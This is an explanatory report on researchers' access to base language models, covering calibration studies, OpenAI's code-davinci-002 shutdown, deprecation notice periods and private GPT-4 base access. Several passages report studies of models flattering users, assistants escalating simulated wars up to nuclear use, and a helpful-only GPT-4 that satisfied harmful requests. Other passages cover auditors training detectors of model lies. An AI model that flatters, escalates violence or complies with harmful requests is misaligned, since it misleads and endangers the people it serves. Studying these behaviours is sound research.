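# Researcher access to base models and the effects of their deprecation

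## What base models are and why researchers ask for them

A base model is a language model that has been through only pretraining, in which it learns to predict text. Post-training, which is further training on instructions, human ratings or graded tasks, turns it into an assistant model such as the one in ChatGPT. Most people use only assistant models. Researchers who study language models often want the base model as well, and for several years they have asked companies for access in posts, surveys and private requests. They have also asked companies to stop withdrawing the base models they already offer. The issue drew wider attention in March 2023, when OpenAI shut down code-davinci-002, which many researchers used as the base model of the GPT-3.5 family.

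### From pretraining to an assistant

Pretraining works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The developer collects a very large body of text, much of it web pages, and at each position the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a text of tokens y₁ to y_N, the quantity that training pushes down is

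−Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁),

which is small when the model gave each actual token a high probability. Nothing in this formula concerns whether the text is true or helpful. A good forecast of a bad web page scores as well as a good forecast of an encyclopedia.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the classic two stages as pretraining on public and licensed data, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer further training. Developers have since added stages. *Position* (2025), a paper on testing base models for reasoning, notes that some developers end pretraining with "mid-training" on a smaller, often specialised set of texts, and that pretraining text can include synthetic data. "Base" therefore refers to a stage of training, and a base model may have been trained on more than raw human writing.

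Suppose a prompt contains only the line "How do I renew a library book?" A base model might continue it as a help page, with "How many times can I renew? What if another reader has reserved it? Select a question to see the answer." On a second try, it might continue it as a forum post, with "I've tried the website twice and it logs me out. Any ideas?" An assistant model would answer with something like "Log in to your library's website, open your list of loans and choose Renew next to the title." The base model continues the prompt as a document in which that line could occur. To get an answer from it, a researcher has to write a document in which an answer is likely to come next, such as a few solved questions followed by an unsolved one.

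That is awkward for customers, and OpenAI's page for its base model *davinci-002* directs most of them to an assistant instead. But much of an assistant's ability is present before post-training begins. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, on average, before and after post-training.

### What researchers do with a base model

The simplest use of a base model is to find out where an assistant's behaviour came from. An assistant that flatters its users may have learned this from human writing or from raters who liked flattery, and studying the assistant alone will not show which. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) examines a similar question about Google's Gemma models, which produced outbursts of despair when a user kept rejecting their answers. Base models are not trained to chat, so the researchers gave the base and assistant versions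 the same half-finished replies and scored the continuations. When the openings were emotionally neutral, 6% of continuations from Gemma's assistant were highly frustrated, compared with 2% from its base model and none from the assistants of two other model families. The base models of all three families gave broadly similar results, which suggests that the difference comes from post-training. These percentages come from only ten puzzle conversations, each continued fifty times, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than the exact figures.

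A behavior can come from both pretraining and post-training. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined the components through which a user's stated opinion influences an assistant's answer, and found the same mechanism in the base model. Post-training had amplified this mechanism but barely changed the components that retrieve the answer. The comparison needed prompts without pronouns for both models, because a prompt such as "I believe the answer is B" assumes that "I" means the user, a convention that post-training introduces.

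Other work needs the model's probabilities, usually as log probabilities (their logarithms). Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability each model gave to the participants' actual responses. Base models beat their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. The average effect was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation for instruction-trained models, but it grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 generation to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. As assistants improve, they are therefore becoming slightly less useful to social scientists who want to simulate human subjects.

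Researchers also draw many continuations from one prompt and rank them, which helps only if the continuations differ. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. In one comparison in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning solved 28.3% of problems in a single try. With 256 tries, it solved 66.8% and its base model solved 68.3%. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) found a similar loss of variety on mathematics and science questions, though on a coding test the trained model stayed ahead of the base model until k reached 16. The same paper tested a sampling method that favours continuations to which the base model gives high probability. With more than one try, the base model sampled this way did better than the reinforcement-trained model in almost all cases.

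By contrast, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found no consistent loss of variety after reinforcement learning. But it stopped at ten tries, too few to show a crossover at 16 or later. At least one of its "base" models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had also already gone through post-training, so that comparison was between two post-trained models. I think the evidence supports only a narrow case for base models. They can match or pass their trained versions when a researcher draws a great many samples, by a point or two in the best-documented case, but they are a poor choice for anyone who wants one good answer.

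The remaining use is fine-tuning, the further training of a model on a smaller chosen dataset. A researcher who fine-tunes an assistant cannot easily tell whether a result came from the new training or the assistant's earlier training. Starting from the base model avoids this problem. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) compared three models from one lineage: a Mistral base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a version that was then also trained on preferences between answers. This let the researchers see at which stage calibration disappeared.

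### The GPT-4 calibration result

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its record. Of all the answers to which it gives a probability of 80%, about 80% should be right. The standard summary is expected calibration error. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share that were correct, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

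ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|.

Suppose a model gives half of its answers with 90% confidence and gets 80% of those right, and gives the other half with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. Its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.05.

In March 2023 OpenAI published a measurement of how closely GPT-4's confidence matched its actual accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The two differed by an average of 0.7 percentage points in the base model and 7.4 points after post-training. The figure became a standard example, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reprinted it. But OpenAI was measuring its own model, and most researchers couldn't repeat the measurement because GPT-4 base was never offered to the general public.

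Researchers could repeat the comparison on other models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) did so on six pairs, again with MMLU.

| Model | Error, base model | Error, assistant in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.040 | 0.137 |
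| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.103 | 0.245 |

In every pair, the assistant has a higher calibration error than its base model, as OpenAI reported for GPT-4, even though the assistant is more accurate. The average increase is 0.158, of which post-training accounts for 0.131 and the chat format for the rest. However, none of these base models comes near the GPT-4 base model's error of 0.007, and the larger Gemma base model has a higher error than GPT-4's assistant had. "Base models are calibrated" is therefore a reasonable rule of thumb for comparing a base model with its assistant, but less reliable for judging a single model.

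Nakkiran and colleagues argue that predicting text produces calibration because miscalibration increases the prediction loss. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident, lowering its confidence in those cases would reduce the loss, and pretraining should already have made that correction if it is easy to learn. The argument doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, which maximises a reward instead of minimising this loss. Results from the Mistral lineage fit this account. The base model and the version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than the version with preference training, which was badly calibrated.

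The argument applies only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to arrive at each answer. It usually cannot do this on mathematics problems that it solves with step-by-step reasoning. Nakkiran and colleagues found that even base models were poorly calibrated on these problems, with too little confidence in answers that were mostly right.

The damage that post-training does to calibration can be reduced. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) also found overconfidence after instruction training, which is in some tension with the milder Mistral result, but it reduced the error by training towards slightly softened targets, with almost no loss of accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recovered part of the loss in calibration without retraining, by presenting the assistant's answer as if the user had written it and then asking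 how likely it was to be right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the persistence of the problem to developers' habit of measuring accuracy but not calibration. If developers changed that habit, one argument for base-model access would weaken, but the argument from tracing behaviour would not.

### Four kinds of access

A request for a base model needs to specify the kind of access, because "access" can mean several things. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, developed a detailed taxonomy of access, used it to analyse published research, and interviewed researchers about the access their work needed. Four kinds matter for the uses above.

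| Access | What it permits |
|---|---|
| Sampling | Sending prompts automatically and collecting the continuations |
| Log probabilities | Measuring calibration, scoring a text the researcher supplies, ranking continuations |
| Fine-tuning | Training the model further on the researcher's own data |
| Weights | Running the model on one's own machines, inspecting and changing its internals, keeping a copy |

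Companies can provide the first three through an API, the interface through which outsiders send text to a model on the company's servers. Log probabilities make rare outputs much easier to study than sampling alone does. If a model gives a continuation a probability of one in a million, a researcher who can only sample may need millions of tries to see it once, while one with log probabilities can read the figure directly. Access to weights provides everything that log probabilities do, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, and studying a model's internal mechanisms usually requires it.

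Giving outsiders more access carries risks for the company. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that outsiders can use log probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture. More access also has diminishing returns for some tasks. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small networks to detect lies by four language models, first from the text of replies, then with word probabilities, then with one internal layer after another. The first internal layer made the crucial difference, and the deeper ones added little.

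The level of access a company gives is separate from which model it gives access to. A company could release an assistant's weights but withhold the base model, or sell samples from a base model without releasing its weights. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) points out to companies worried about theft that they can provide base-model access without handing over weights.

### Deprecation, shutdown and checking a result

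Researchers can use a model through an API only as long as the company runs it. Deprecation is the announcement that a model will retire on a set date, and shutdown is when it stops answering requests. Researchers can still use the model between the two. For example, OpenAI has labelled davinci-002 as deprecated but still lists a price of $2 per million tokens.

Shutting down a model not only takes away a convenient tool but also keeps researchers from checking earlier experiments that used it. AI Snake Oil's newsletter post *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* explains that small changes in a model can have large effects on results, so checking an experiment requires the exact model it used. If a second team repeats the work on a newer model and gets a different answer, nobody can tell whether the cause is the change of model or an error in the original paper.

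## The shutdown of code-davinci-002 and OpenAI's offer to researchers

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made this argument in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, in response to OpenAI's announcement to users on Monday, 20 March 2023, that it would shut down its Codex models that Thursday. Codex was a family of models for writing code, but researchers used its strongest model, code-davinci-002, for much more than code.

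### A code model as the base of GPT-3.5

OpenAI built its general-purpose GPT-3.5 models from code-davinci-002. According to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), code-davinci-002 descended from GPT-3 and was trained on natural language and billions of lines of public source code. OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by training code-davinci-002 further on human-written demonstrations and on model answers that people had given the top score. It then used reinforcement learning to make an improved version, text-davinci-003. *Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code* (2023) describes the same lineage and cites OpenAI's "Model index for researchers", which OpenAI has since taken down.

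OpenAI's surviving documentation fits this account. *Deprecations*, the company's running list of retired models, lists code-davinci-002 under "Base GPT models", alongside the original GPT-3 base models. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*, a similar list for customers who use OpenAI's models through Azure, groups it with text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 under GPT-3.5.

The code in code-davinci-002's training data limits some comparisons. Researchers can compare the model with text-davinci-002 to see what instruction training changed, but its differences from the original GPT-3 are harder to interpret because those two models also learned from different data.

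The model was also free to use, and it accepted requests of up to 8,001 tokens, compared with 4,097 for text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The higher limit let researchers fit more solved examples in a prompt.

### Three days' notice

A user posted OpenAI's email in *Who is still using Codex?*, a thread on the company's developer forum. In it, OpenAI reminded customers that Codex had been a free, limited beta since 2021. It told them all to move to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, because its newest models had become good at coding. OpenAI's list of retired models now recommends GPT-4o instead, which OpenAI did not release until May 2024.

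GPT-3.5 Turbo was a reasonable substitute for someone who wanted help with programming. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023) said it was probably better at coding. But it was an assistant model and accepted prompts only in a chat format. One forum user, whose prompts ran to more than 5,000 tokens, pointed out that the new limit was 4,096. GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't give log probabilities either. In July 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* still listed them among the gaps the company was trying to close in its chat interface. Researchers who followed OpenAI's advice therefore lost both the base model and the log probabilities they needed to measure calibration directly.

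Complaints began within hours. On Twitter, jkronand (2023) described a half-finished tutorial on prompting methods that raise scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The tutorial used code-davinci-002, and jkronand wrote that all the papers in that field from the past year or so had used it too. In a later reply, jkronand conceded that text-davinci-003 was probably a close replacement, but still wanted a fixed model for comparing prompting techniques.

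Developers objected for commercial reasons. Some forum users had products running on Codex and did not want to rewrite their prompts for a chat model. In *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, the software developer Simon Willison called the decision "a major strategic misstep" that was shaking confidence in OpenAI as a platform just as competition was growing.

OpenAI soon partly reversed its decision. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote, "We didn't realize how much people liked this model," and promised to keep supporting it for researchers. Logan Kilpatrick, a spokesperson, said researchers would have to apply for access through the Researcher Access Program. Kilpatrick also defended the original decision, saying in remarks quoted by The Decoder that Codex had been free, in a limited beta and heavily rate-limited from the start, and was separate from OpenAI's "actual widely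 available models".

### How much research depended on Codex

To estimate how many papers the shutdown affected, Kapoor and Narayanan searched the preprint server arXiv for computer science papers from after August 2021 with "Codex" in the abstract, and found 96. They said this was probably an undercount because it left out papers published elsewhere and papers still in progress. They put the total at "about a hundred" in one part of their post, but warned in another that "hundreds" of papers would no longer be reproducible.

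Their search supports the lower figure. For the true count to be in the "hundreds", the search would have had to miss at least as many papers as it found. That is possible, since a paper on prompting might name code-davinci-002 only in its methods section. But the search could also have picked up papers that mentioned Codex without running it, so the true count could be below 96.

A larger problem is that the count covers every Codex model and every use, so nobody can tell from it how many papers depended on a base model. A team that used Codex to write Python functions could switch to a later assistant, though it couldn't reproduce its exact results, but research on how models predict text before instruction training needed code-davinci-002 or something very like it.

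Results can also be "no longer reproducible" to different degrees. If a team saved the model's outputs, others can still recheck its statistics, but they cannot rerun the experiment or try a new prompt on the same model. Researchers who had not finished their experiments were worse off.

One person replied to jkronand that academics should use open-source software and that nobody should be surprised when a company closes its own API. This is sound advice for future projects, and Kapoor and Narayanan also recommended open models such as BLOOM, but it doesn't help with papers that already exist. In another reply, someone asked how much effort researchers should put into studying one model when the best model keeps changing. That is a fair question about research that aims to describe the current state of the art, but it applies less to research on prompting methods, which uses a fixed model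 to measure their effects.

OpenAI's point about the free beta is correct but incomplete. The company had not promised to keep Codex running and lost no fees by closing it. But its index for researchers had helped them identify code-davinci-002 as the origin of the GPT-3.5 models, and OpenAI could have predicted that they would study the model.

Kapoor and Narayanan were too pessimistic in expecting little reproducible research on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They based this on OpenAI's plan to keep each fixed version, or snapshot, for only three months, but OpenAI kept the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 until March 2026. However, it announced that from January 2024 only existing users could use that snapshot, so a team that had not already used it might have been unable to check someone else's result even while the snapshot was still running.

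### Access after the shutdown date

OpenAI's promise to researchers was vague. Applicants had to fill in a form, and OpenAI decided whom to approve. Kapoor and Narayanan complained that the company had not explained who counted as a researcher, how long a decision would take or how many people it would accept. OpenAI offered access only "for a limited period of time" and gave no end date. Forum users who read Altman's message were also unsure what "researchers" meant.

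The model kept running after the shutdown date of 23 March 2023. Ten weeks later, on 2 June, OpenAI posted a status page notice, *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023), about a failure that had lasted fifteen minutes. OpenAI's list of retired models gives code-davinci-002 two shutdown dates, 23 March 2023 and 4 January 2024. The most likely explanation is that general access ended on the first date and access for approved researchers on the second. The list has prices for the other base models shut down in January but none for code-davinci-002, as one would expect if paying customers could no longer use it. OpenAI also left it out of the public announcement of the January shutdowns. If this reading is right, the "limited period" lasted a little over nine months.

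Microsoft closed code-davinci-002 to new Azure deployments on 6 July 2023 but let customers with existing deployments keep using it until 14 June 2024. So for fifteen months after the first shutdown date, researchers needed either OpenAI's approval or an Azure deployment to use the model.

People outside both groups had at least one other route. A post titled *Researchers and writers can apply for proxy access* invited AI safety researchers and creative writers to apply for access to code-davinci-002, which it described as the GPT-3.5 base model. Under proxy access, someone with access to a model submits other people's prompts and returns the continuations. The post recommended Loom, a tool that generates several continuations of a prompt and arranges them in a tree, so the user can follow some branches and discard others. It also listed davinci-002 as publicly available, so the post dates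 from the summer of 2023 or later.

The scheme reached writers, whom OpenAI's promise to researchers did not cover. But its users depended on an intermediary's access, and no volunteer could keep the model running after OpenAI switched it off.

### davinci-002 and babbage-002

On 6 July 2023 OpenAI announced that it would replace the four original GPT-3 base models with two new ones on 4 January 2024. The new babbage-002 would replace ada and babbage, and davinci-002 would replace curie and davinci. Both were base models, but OpenAI presented them as successors to GPT-3. The GPT-3.5 base model, code-davinci-002, had no base-model successor. OpenAI's list of retired models gives its replacement as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an instruction-trained model.

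As part of the changeover, OpenAI would automatically redirect requests for davinci to davinci-002. A researcher who reran a 2022 davinci script in 2024 would have got results from a different model, with no error message.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said that its chat interface accounted for 97% of GPT use through the API. It had no plans to publicly release new models on the older Completions interface, which base models used to continue a given text. This was a reasonable commercial judgement given the usage figures, but it meant that davinci-002 might be the last base model OpenAI released publicly for researchers to use.

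*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) used davinci-002 as the main base model in a comparison of machine writing styles because it was the last available model in its family that had not gone through reinforcement learning. Its age was also an advantage, since the developers of newer base models such as Llama and Mistral may have trained them on text written by other language models, which would make it harder to study how a model writes before post-training. OpenAI gives davinci-002's knowledge cutoff as September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

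OpenAI withdrew the two models in stages. In August 2024 it announced the end of new fine-tuning, which stopped on 28 October. Microsoft retired both models on Azure in January 2025. On 26 September 2025 OpenAI listed them among older models with declining use and scheduled its own shutdown of them for 28 September 2026. The replacements it recommended, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5 mini, are both assistant models. OpenAI also scheduled gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which it had named as the successor to code-davinci-002, for shutdown on the same date.

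The shutdown appears to have gone ahead. *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026), a 7 October post on the technology blog Digital Matters, reports that OpenAI shut down both models on 28 September. A blog post is weak evidence by itself, but by November OpenAI had also removed the models from its list of upcoming shutdowns. The catalogue entry for davinci-002 that still shows a price is therefore out of date.

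Customers who had already fine-tuned davinci-002 or babbage-002 got a few more weeks, until 23 October. In *Deprecation notice* (2026), a forum thread about that round of shutdowns, one user asked OpenAI to spare the fine-tuned models in particular, because people had spent so much time adjusting them. Customers couldn't rebuild their models on OpenAI's platform because it had stopped accepting new training on either base model two years earlier.

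OpenAI's public API now very probably offers no base model. In August 2026 the company's full catalogue, OpenAI's *Models*, described only davinci-002 and babbage-002 as base models or replacements for base models. This is an inference from the catalogue, and it doesn't cover private arrangements such as those for GPT-4 base. OpenAI also uses "base model" in another sense, for any model that a customer fine-tunes, even if that model is an assistant.

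### Notice periods since 2023

OpenAI gave much longer notice for its later base-model shutdowns than for Codex. It has recently given less notice for some assistant models.

| Models | Notice | Shutdown | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 and other Codex models | 20 March 2023 | 23 March 2023 | 3 days |
| Original GPT-3 base models | 6 July 2023 | 4 January 2024 | 6 months |
| davinci-002 and babbage-002 | 26 September 2025 | 28 September 2026 | 1 year |
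| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 (assistant models) | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |

OpenAI's written policy now requires at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months' for specialised variants and image models. Preview models may get much less, and OpenAI's example is two weeks. The GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 shutdowns appear to conflict with this policy, since neither model looks like a preview or a specialised variant. In October 2026 a user of OpenAI's developer forum complained that the shutdowns came "without required notice".

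The six-month minimum notice might not have helped Codex users, because OpenAI regarded Codex as a limited beta. The closest category today is the preview model, for which the standard is two weeks' notice. Codex users got only three days, but two weeks would not have saved many research projects.

Longer notice helps most with work in progress. A team with six months or a year can finish its runs and save outputs that others may want to examine. But a team that wants to check a paper often starts only after the paper comes out, when the model may already be gone, and longer notice only postpones this problem. OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity. They have to ask its sales team, and OpenAI doesn't publish a price.

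### The Researcher Access Program today

OpenAI still runs the program through which it promised access to code-davinci-002, but it could not make the same promise under the current terms, which limit researchers to publicly available models. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* offers up to $1,000 of API credit, valid for twelve months, for research on subjects such as alignment, misuse and the social effects of AI. At davinci-002's price of $2 per million tokens, a full grant would have paid for 500 million tokens, which is plenty for most experiments, but that model is no longer available.

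The rules are clearer than in 2023. OpenAI reviews applications every three months and pays successful applicants four to six weeks later. Under OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must have an active affiliation with an academic institution or other research organisation, or belong to a nonprofit that does research. Independent safety researchers and novelists, who could apply to the proxy scheme, do not qualify.

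## GPT-4 base and what closed labs share

The Researcher Access Program's terms limit it to public models, so it also excludes GPT-4 base, which outsiders could use only by private arrangement. OpenAI appears never to have said who those outsiders were or how it chose them. The available information comes from users' recollections and research papers that name the model.

### Who had access

Recollections differ on how easy it was to get access to GPT-4 base. In late 2023, someone asking other users for their impressions of the model wrote that OpenAI gave access very selectively and that it was hard to get. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties*, a July 2026 post by Cleo Nardo, remembered OpenAI handing the model out "liberally". The commenter said outsiders could have got a key by sending a Slack message, but most didn't care because the assistant was so much more useful.

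Both accounts could be accurate. To reach OpenAI on Slack, a researcher had to share a channel with its staff or know someone who did. Access may have been easy for safety researchers with contacts at the company and very hard for a university group without any. The 2026 commenter was also recalling events from three years earlier, and hedged the account.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on language models, got a much smaller number, but for a different model, code-davinci-002. After Altman promised that researchers could keep using it, Gwern could find only the pseudonymous researcher janus and perhaps two others with access, plus some people who used the model through them. The three editors of *I Am Code*, a 2023 book of code-davinci-002's poems, applied and apparently never got access. Gwern's count is evidence that OpenAI gave few researchers the access it promised, but it isn't evidence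 about GPT-4 base.

Public evidence doesn't show how many people had access to GPT-4 base or when their access ended, partly because of confidentiality. One researcher recalls a programme that gave perhaps five to ten people early access to versions of GPT-4, on condition that they not reveal the programme's existence. It isn't clear whether those versions included the base model.

Some accounts of early GPT-4 also concern a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Gwern cited Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 for two months before its release, as someone who had used the base model. But the passages Gwern quoted describe a model that OpenAI had trained heavily on human feedback to be "purely helpful", and that tried to satisfy any request, however harmful. A base model has no such training. The 2026 commenter said that helpful-only models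 are the ones labs do not hand out freely.

### One user's impressions

The fullest public description of GPT-4 base is a collection of notes posted in late 2023 by janus, who had already worked extensively with earlier base models. The notes are taken mostly from Discord messages and are one user's impressions, with no scoring or comparison group.

janus had the model write four continuations of 100 tokens each, kept the best one, sometimes cut it off partway, and repeated the process in Loom, the branching tool that the proxy-access scheme also recommended. Four continuations almost always included one worth pursuing. More than half of the rejected ones were good enough for janus to bookmark.

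The person choosing among the options in this procedure deserves some of the credit for the quality of the finished text. A 2,000-token passage would require about twenty choices among four options, making it one of roughly a trillion (4²⁰) possible results. But janus had used similar methods with older models, so the comparison between models deserves more weight than the praise for any one passage.

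In that comparison, janus found GPT-4 base far more capable than code-davinci-002, and thought the improvement was much bigger than the one from GPT-3 to code-davinci-002. On technical subjects the older models wrote a lot of nonsense, while GPT-4 base's mistakes more often looked like slips. janus also called it useful for alignment research while the field had no settled methods. Reading its continuations gave janus new ideas, and janus thought access to such a model in 2020 would have put janus's research much further ahead. For example, janus said the model had reconstructed the central ideas of *Simulators*, janus's essay on language models, from a description of GPT models and an imitation of janus's voice.

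Readers could not check how much of the essay the prompt had already revealed, because janus was still waiting for OpenAI's permission to share the outputs. This is a serious limit on private access as a basis for research, since the user could report conclusions but not the evidence for them.

According to the notes, earlier base models turned slightly incoherent prompts into something dreamlike. GPT-4 base tended to break down instead, and several times it produced a complaint about the gibberish and then ended the document. It was also harder to steer. With older models, janus could reach almost any outcome by choosing among continuations, but GPT-4 base sometimes kept to one reading of the prompt whichever continuations janus chose.

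Gwern suggested that a stronger predictor, perhaps trained on more or cleaner text, would infer more from every detail of a prompt. This fits how pretraining works, because a typo or a change of tone is evidence about the kind of document it comes from, and a model that uses such evidence well will predict the next token better. Gwern's suggestion would also explain another of janus's observations, that the model guessed well about a prompt's author after a few careful paragraphs but assumed someone more typical when it had less text.

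A researcher with access to log probabilities could test the idea by adding the same small error to many prompts and measuring how much each model's predictions changed. janus's notes contain no such measurement, and janus had only two deep, open-ended sessions with the model.

### GPT-4 base in a wargame study

At least one university team used GPT-4 base in a published experiment. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put language models in charge of eight fictional nations. In each run, one model controlled all eight nations for 14 turns. On every turn, each nation could send messages to the others and choose up to three of 27 actions, from trade agreements to a nuclear attack. GPT-3.5 then summarised the consequences for the next turn. The runs started from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack,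 and the researchers scored the severity of the actions that followed.

"Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, the chat version of Llama 2 and GPT-4 base in simulated wargames. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

GPT-4 and GPT-4 base were the closest to a matched pair in the study, so comparing them bears on whether post-training makes a model less warlike. Rivera and colleagues expected the base model to give less precise answers and take less care over safety, and they presented its results separately because it did not represent the models that companies deploy. GPT-4 base also accepted less text, so they shortened its prompts by leaving out the record of past actions and relying on the summaries of consequences.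 Their tests of alternative prompts suggested that this made no significant difference.

A harder problem is that the prompts were instructions to make decisions for a nation and to give reasoning and a list of actions in a fixed format. A base model might continue them as a policy exercise or a thriller. GPT-4 base could therefore have ordered an attack because of the kind of story the prompt resembled, and in this experiment that is hard to separate from the effect of missing safety training.

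The researchers released their code and simulation data, so anyone can recheck the scoring, but rerunning the GPT-4 base part of the experiment requires OpenAI's cooperation. They list popularity and "our access to them" among their reasons for choosing the five models, an example of how private access influences which comparisons researchers make.

### What researchers have asked for

Bucknall and Trager tried to measure the effect of access on research more generally. In April 2023 they collected 66 papers on AI safety and recorded how each team had accessed the models it studied.

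| Affiliation | Papers | Internal access | API | Open-source model | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 37 | 26 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| University | 18 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Company and university | 10 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Independent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sample began with papers from five AI organisations and then added papers that cited them, so it probably exaggerates the companies' share of the field. The difference in how company and university researchers accessed models is harder to dismiss. None of the 19 papers on alignment used an API, and nearly three quarters of them fine-tuned internal or open models.

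Bucknall and Trager's taxonomy has a separate category for related material such as training data. The taxonomy includes base models as members of "model families", sets of related models that differ in size or amount of fine-tuning. Their paper recommends that companies offer such families through a dedicated research API and keep old versions available after releasing newer ones.

The researchers also interviewed 12 people in the field. Seven of them, all at universities, said access often decided whether they took on a project. One interviewee described base models as powerful but much less reliable than assistants, and thought some behaviours might appear only after training on human feedback. On this view, a base model is valuable mainly alongside the assistant made from it.

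Sometimes researchers lacked only information about how models were trained. Bucknall and Trager cite a 2023 paper whose authors gave up comparing GPT-3 with InstructGPT, its instruction-trained successor, because they did not know whether the two had the same base model. They also cite an earlier case in which janus had based explanations on the assumption that an OpenAI model had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and later learned that it had not. OpenAI could have answered both questions with a short statement, without sharing another model.

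A year later, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, reviewed the access that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection offered. Their report, supported by the Mozilla Foundation, concluded that researchers often lacked full access to base models, model families and the filters that companies add to finished products. They wanted base-model access so that researchers could study a model's intrinsic characteristics and the risks that remain if someone disables its safeguards.

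These two purposes call for different models. A researcher studying what pretraining produced needs the base model. A helpful-only version is usually better for testing what a criminal could do with a model that no longer refuses, because a base model may fail at a dangerous task just by not treating the prompt as an instruction. A researcher who asks for "the model without safeguards" could therefore get the wrong one.

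Harrington and Vermeulen also objected to companies deciding who gets access, because a company can favour research that suits its priorities or threatens its business less. They proposed a programme with an independent intermediary.

In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and other researchers campaigned for a "safe harbour", asking companies to protect good-faith safety testing from account suspensions and legal action. Harrington and Vermeulen explain that testers worried because someone trying to make a model produce forbidden content looks to the company like an attacker, and because Midjourney had closed accounts without refunds when researchers used them to investigate copyright infringement. A safe harbour helps people who study models they can already reach, but it doesn't oblige a company to offer a base model.

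In the most recent request, for "model access parity", Nardo wants outside safety organisations to have nearly the same models as employees of the leading labs, mainly to help with their own work. Nardo warns that the best internal models may be three to six months ahead of public ones, and that this gap will matter more as AI speeds up research. Nardo attributes the gap to unreleased models, late releases, safeguards, prices and limits on techniques such as fine-tuning. Base models are not among Nardo's priorities, which is reasonable because an assistant is more useful to someone who wants help with research.

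A commenter replying to Nardo distinguished using AI from studying it. For study, the commenter wanted fine-tuning, access to internals and the ability to write the beginning of an assistant's reply. Writing the beginning lets a researcher make the assistant continue a chosen text much as a base model would, but post-training still affects the continuation.

### Why companies hold back

Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* reported in July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic have given misuse as a reason for restricting access to weights. Someone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, and the company cannot take the model back. Misuse is a weaker reason to withhold API access to base models, because the company could monitor users or cut them off.

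The labs have said much less about base models in particular. OpenAI came closest to an explanation in 2023, when it said that chat accounted for nearly all GPT use through its API. The 2026 commenter also gives low demand as the reason few outsiders used GPT-4 base. But most of those outsiders presumably wanted a useful tool. A better assistant can't replace a base model for someone measuring calibration or tracing a behaviour to its origin, so weak general demand doesn't show that the research need is small.

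Outside researchers have inferred other reasons. Bucknall and Trager point to the risk of leakage. Competitors can train a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one, and someone with extensive access to a model's internal activations could approximately reconstruct its weights. Sampling text creates only the first risk, which companies already accept when they sell their assistants. Log probabilities reveal more than text does. Harrington and Vermeulen report that by 2024 researchers had shown they could identify a model's top layer from its raw output scores, but not the layers beneath.

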